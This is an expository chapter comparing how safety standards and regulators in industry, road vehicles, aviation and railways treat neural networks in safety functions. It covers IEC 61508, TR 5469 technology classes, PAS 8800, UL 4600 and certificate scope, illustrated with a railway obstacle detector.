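The software part of IEC 61508, last revised in 2010, includes a table of software design techniques. The table lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use the technique at SIL 2 to SIL 4 if they record their reasons and get the assessor's agreement to them.

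Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* treats the line as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe read it more narrowly. They point to the explanation in Part 7 of the standard, which describes AI as a way to predict and correct faults, plan maintenance and supervise a system. The AI's rules are supposed to come directly from the specification, so that engineers can check them against it. This description fits rule-based programs much better than neural networks, which have no such rules to check.

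The entry would cover an AI program that detected a failing brake controller and changed its settings. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, has the same mark in the next line of the table. Braband and Schäbe explain that both techniques would make a controller unpredictable just when something has gone wrong. The network in an obstacle detector doesn't correct faults in the control system, so on this reading the entry doesn't apply to it.

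The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it gives the developers little practical help. They still have to meet the rest of the standard, which assumes that engineers can trace each part of a program back to a requirement. The failure-rate target also stays the same. Braband and Schäbe note that a hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box, so a SIL 3 function remains SIL 3 whether a relay, a program or a network performs it.

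### Three classes of AI technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI much more directly. It is a technical report, which offers guidance and sets no requirements. An international AI committee wrote it in liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, according to Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces its text. The report divides AI technology into three classes:

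| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are sufficient | A simple formula whose parameters engineers set by hand |
| II | Existing standards are not sufficient, but additional methods can reduce the risk as far as necessary | A network with extra tests and a monitor that together meet the target |
| III | Existing standards are not sufficient, and no known additional methods fill the gap | A network whose developers have no way to show that it is safe enough |

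One component can contain elements of several classes. The library code that runs a network is ordinary software and belongs to class I, while the trained model more likely belongs to class II or III. A learned model can qualify for class I if engineers can analyse what it has learned and confirm it as engineering knowledge. They might do this for a formula that relates braking distance to speed and rail moisture, but hardly for an image-recognition network with millions of weights.

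The report also grades how a system uses AI. The railway examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that makes automated decisions | A tool that helps write the braking software |
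| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A program that predicts trespassing, so that trains avoid some encounters |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate passenger information system |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, which rules out a detector that keeps learning in service. At level D, developers can use AI of any class, because safety depends on keeping the AI separate from the safety function.

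For class II, the report suggests a procedure covering data collection, training and operation. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, such as robustness, then methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the results. They must also give an overall argument that the criteria agree with a general principle of acceptable risk, for example that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Egawa and Mariani list criteria for single pixels, images, sequences of images and whole datasets. For an obstacle detector, the criteria for sequences matter most, because misses on successive images are related.

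It is difficult to decide whether a network belongs to class II or class III, because class II requires that additional methods can reduce the risk as far as necessary, and this is what the assessor is trying to find out. The class also depends on the target failure rate. A network that misses slightly fewer than 1 obstacle in 100 could meet the German proposal of 1% failure on demand, but it could not meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour by itself, however carefully its developers tested it.

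Egawa and Mariani describe three designs that can help:

- A conventional backup takes over when a detector recognises unsafe conditions. The backup may simply stop the train.
- A conventional supervisor restricts the AI to actions within safe limits.
- Several networks do the same job, and a voter combines their answers.

They reserve the third design for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits are available. This order is sensible because several networks are likely to share some mistakes. To reduce shared mistakes, they suggest using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. These measures should help, but none comes with a figure for how often the networks will still fail together.

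### The third edition of IEC 61508

The classes are also due to be added to IEC 61508 itself. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and two days later IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still had the status "in development". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

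The draft that national committees received in February 2025 shows how the edition might treat AI. IEC added definitions of "software technology classes" to Part 4, the standard's glossary. The British standards body BSI published the scope of Part 1, which sets the general requirements:

| Technology class | Scope of the 2025 draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|
| I | The standard applies |
| II | The standard applies together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
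| III | Not included for software, though the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs it |

Part 3 of the same draft, which covers software, is inconsistent with Part 1. BSI lists classes I, II and III in its scope, without making TS 22440 a condition for any of them. This may be a drafting error, since TR 5469 defines class III as technology for which no adequate methods exist. If the final text kept this wording, a supplier could cite Part 3 to claim that the standard covers a class III network, and an assessor could cite Part 1 to reject the claim.

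IEC's summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification of the scope on AI and references to external guidance. It does not mention class III, so it does not settle the matter. IEC also lists ten main changes to the software part, none of which mentions AI. One covers "data driven systems", but in IEC 61508 this term means conventional software that engineers configure with data, such as a station's layout, rather than machine learning.

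Several other changes could still affect a system that contains a network. The software part extends its rules for reusing existing software to SC 3 and SC 4, and clarifies its requirements on formal methods, such as mathematical proof. Both changes matter for the conventional software around the network. The edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability an element achieves, which should make it harder to present an SC 3 development process as proof of a SIL 3 failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood had criticised Annex D, which covers evidence from past use, and IEC has now added explanations and examples to it.

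The rules for class II components are to come from TS 22440, which AI and functional safety specialists are writing in a joint working group, according to BSI. It will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples of application. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026. A technical specification needs a further vote after that stage. If the new IEC 61508 appears before the requirements in TS 22440 are final, developers of class II components will be permitted to use IEC 61508 but will not yet have the rules that go with it.

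### Road vehicles

Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a format that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification adapts an existing standard, ISO 26262, to cover malfunctions of an AI system. It also extends another, ISO 21448, to cover functional insufficiencies, such as a network's inability to recognise an unusual vehicle.

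ISO says that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project and re-evaluate it periodically. The specification gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for the AI system, managing data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in service. It also covers validating and approving a network again after retraining.

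One clause of the specification covers the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments. The specification leaves the analysis of the vehicle's hazards to other standards, so the tolerable risk has to come from those standards. Under ISO 21448, developers choose an acceptance criterion, such as an accident rate no higher than that of human drivers, and work out how much testing would support it, so their choice of criterion limits how demanding the result can be.

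PAS 8800 does not use the three technology classes, although ISO notes that AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient corresponds to class I. PAS 8800 also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO plans to reissue the document in parts. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists proposals registered on 10 February 2026 for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

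UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, relies even more heavily on an assurance case. Braband and Schäbe, who examined the 2019 draft, observe that it tells developers what to argue but not how. Its preface states that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The published standard lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no failure rate. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold in service. For a claim that a network misses at most 1 obstacle in 100, one indicator could be the share of obstacles that another sensor detects but the network misses.

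UL 4600's list of topics makes it harder to overlook a hazard, and its safety performance indicators can expose a false claim after deployment. But two companies could conform to the standard with very different levels of risk, because each sets its own target.

### Aviation

Aviation has clearer numerical targets, but they apply to failures of aircraft functions, whether or not those functions use AI, rather than to a model's accuracy. Applicants have to work out what a target means for a network, as Pai did for the No Entry sign detector.

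The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work together with one; EASA left more autonomous systems for later. Applicants have to provide *learning assurance*, which means evidence that the developers managed the data, training and verification properly. They also have to provide quantified bounds on how well the model will perform on new data, and account for its performance in the system's safety assessment. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

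Such bounds can help with modest targets. Testing against Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss. If missing a sign were catastrophic instead of minor, the limit would be a million times lower and the test would need about 15 billion approaches.

SAE, an American engineering society, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are developing a more detailed process standard. Egawa and Mariani listed it in 2022 as AS6983, a standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. SAE later reclassified it as a recommended practice instead of a standard and renamed it ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). It was still a draft in 2025. It follows the process-based approach of DO-178C.

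### Railways

The railway sector offers the least to developers of AI safety functions. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its table of design techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against AI in software with basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1, and is stricter for safety functions.

A draft amendment from April 2026 adds explanations but no new technical requirements. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reports that the drafters consider standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses too immature to refer to, and are unwilling to relax the existing provisions without such standards. The amendment therefore focuses on AI tools that help people write, test or document railway software. It clarifies that the table covers software that runs in service and does not apply directly to these tools. National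 members of the European committee had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and publication is planned for April 2027.

Like Khlaaf, the drafters see a trained network as hard to approve because its behaviour comes from data rather than from traceable requirements. They add that the data probably don't represent every possible input, which makes it hard to show how much of that behaviour the tests have covered. If the network performs a SIL function, the program that defines it and the algorithm that trains it must meet the requirements for that SIL. For the obstacle detector, these requirements cover almost everything except the trained weights, which determine whether it recognises a person.

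The main things missing are an accepted method for assessing those weights and an official target for obstacle detection. European railway law lets an operator offer an explicit estimate of the new system's risk instead of a comparison with human drivers, for whom no firm figure exists. An independent assessment body then checks the justification. But the estimate requires a failure rate for the network.

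### Approval of automated cars

Vehicle regulators avoid part of this problem by approving the whole driving function instead of the network. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without constant supervision by the driver, who must stay ready to take over. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority audits the company's safety management, examines its documents and tests the car.

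In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft makes the safety case a central requirement and combines it with an audit of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and public roads, and in-service reports. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which is harder to quantify than the average driver because accident statistics include careless drivers.

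The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a fleet would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to support that limit, nearly three times Waymo's driverless distance by June 2026. A manufacturer can't have this evidence before approval, so the approval authority has to rely on arguments about design, simulation and shorter tests.

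### What a certificate covers

In December 2021, the German authority KBA approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation No. 157, the first approval of its kind. The approval allowed the car to drive itself on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h. The safety argument was based on the complete system, which includes several kinds of sensor, redundant steering and brakes, strict operating conditions and a driver who can take over. The approval does not assign a SIL, or an equivalent failure rate, to any neural network in the car.

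Certificates for components are even easier to misread. Under the 2025 draft of IEC 61508, the SIL concept can apply to hardware that runs any class of AI, but BSI notes that the standard does not give a final SIL to only part of a safety function. A supplier could therefore obtain a certificate stating that an AI processor is suitable for SIL 3 functions, and a customer might wrongly assume that the certificate also covers the network running on it.

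The difference can be very large. Suppose the processor in an obstacle detector fails dangerously once in 10⁹ hours, and the network running on it misses 1 obstacle in 100. If a train meets an obstacle once in 3,000 hours, the network misses one every 300,000 hours. The processor's certificate would be accurate, but the processor would cause only about one in 3,300 of the detector's dangerous failures.

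A certificate may also cover a development process or a software library, neither of which determines what a trained network recognises. An assessor who receives a certificate should check whether it covers the trained weights and, if so, which version and under what operating conditions.

Complete public safety arguments are also rare. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of none for any AI application. The SMIRK pedestrian detection project published one in 2022, but publishing a safety argument does not mean that the system has been certified.

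### The routes compared

| Route | Numerical target | Required testing | Required argument | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | PFD or PFH range for the whole function | Methods that depend on the SIL, with no minimum number of failure-free hours for new software | Reasons for any technique marked "not recommended" | Assessor with more independence for higher risks |
| IEC 61508 (2025 draft) with TS 22440 | PFD or PFH range for the whole function | Additional verification for class II | Why the additional methods reduce the risk enough | New requirements on levels of independence |
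| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 | Limits for random hardware failures, and a criterion for remaining risk that developers choose | Enough to support the chosen criterion | Assurance argument for the project | Reviewers with more independence at higher ASILs |
| UL 4600 | None | Whatever the safety case relies on | Safety case that addresses the listed topics | Independent assessor |
| EASA guidance | Limit per flight hour for each failure condition | Tests on separate data, with bounds on performance on new data | Learning assurance and a safety assessment | Aviation authority |
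| EN 50716 and European railway law | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per hour for the most serious technical failures | No accepted method for trained weights | Risk estimate or comparison with an existing system | Independent assessment body |
| UN and EU vehicle approval | Careful human driver (UN), or an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (EU) | Track and road tests | Evidence of no unreasonable risk, in a safety case under the new UN draft | Approval authority |

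Most routes let developers decide how much to test, so much depends on what the assessor can check. Braband and Schäbe insist that developers disclose the model to the assessor. Their classifier uses a single measured number, so an assessor can verify its mathematics directly. An assessor can learn little from reading the weights of an image-recognition network, and so also needs the training data, the complete test records and, ideally, recordings that the developers have never seen.
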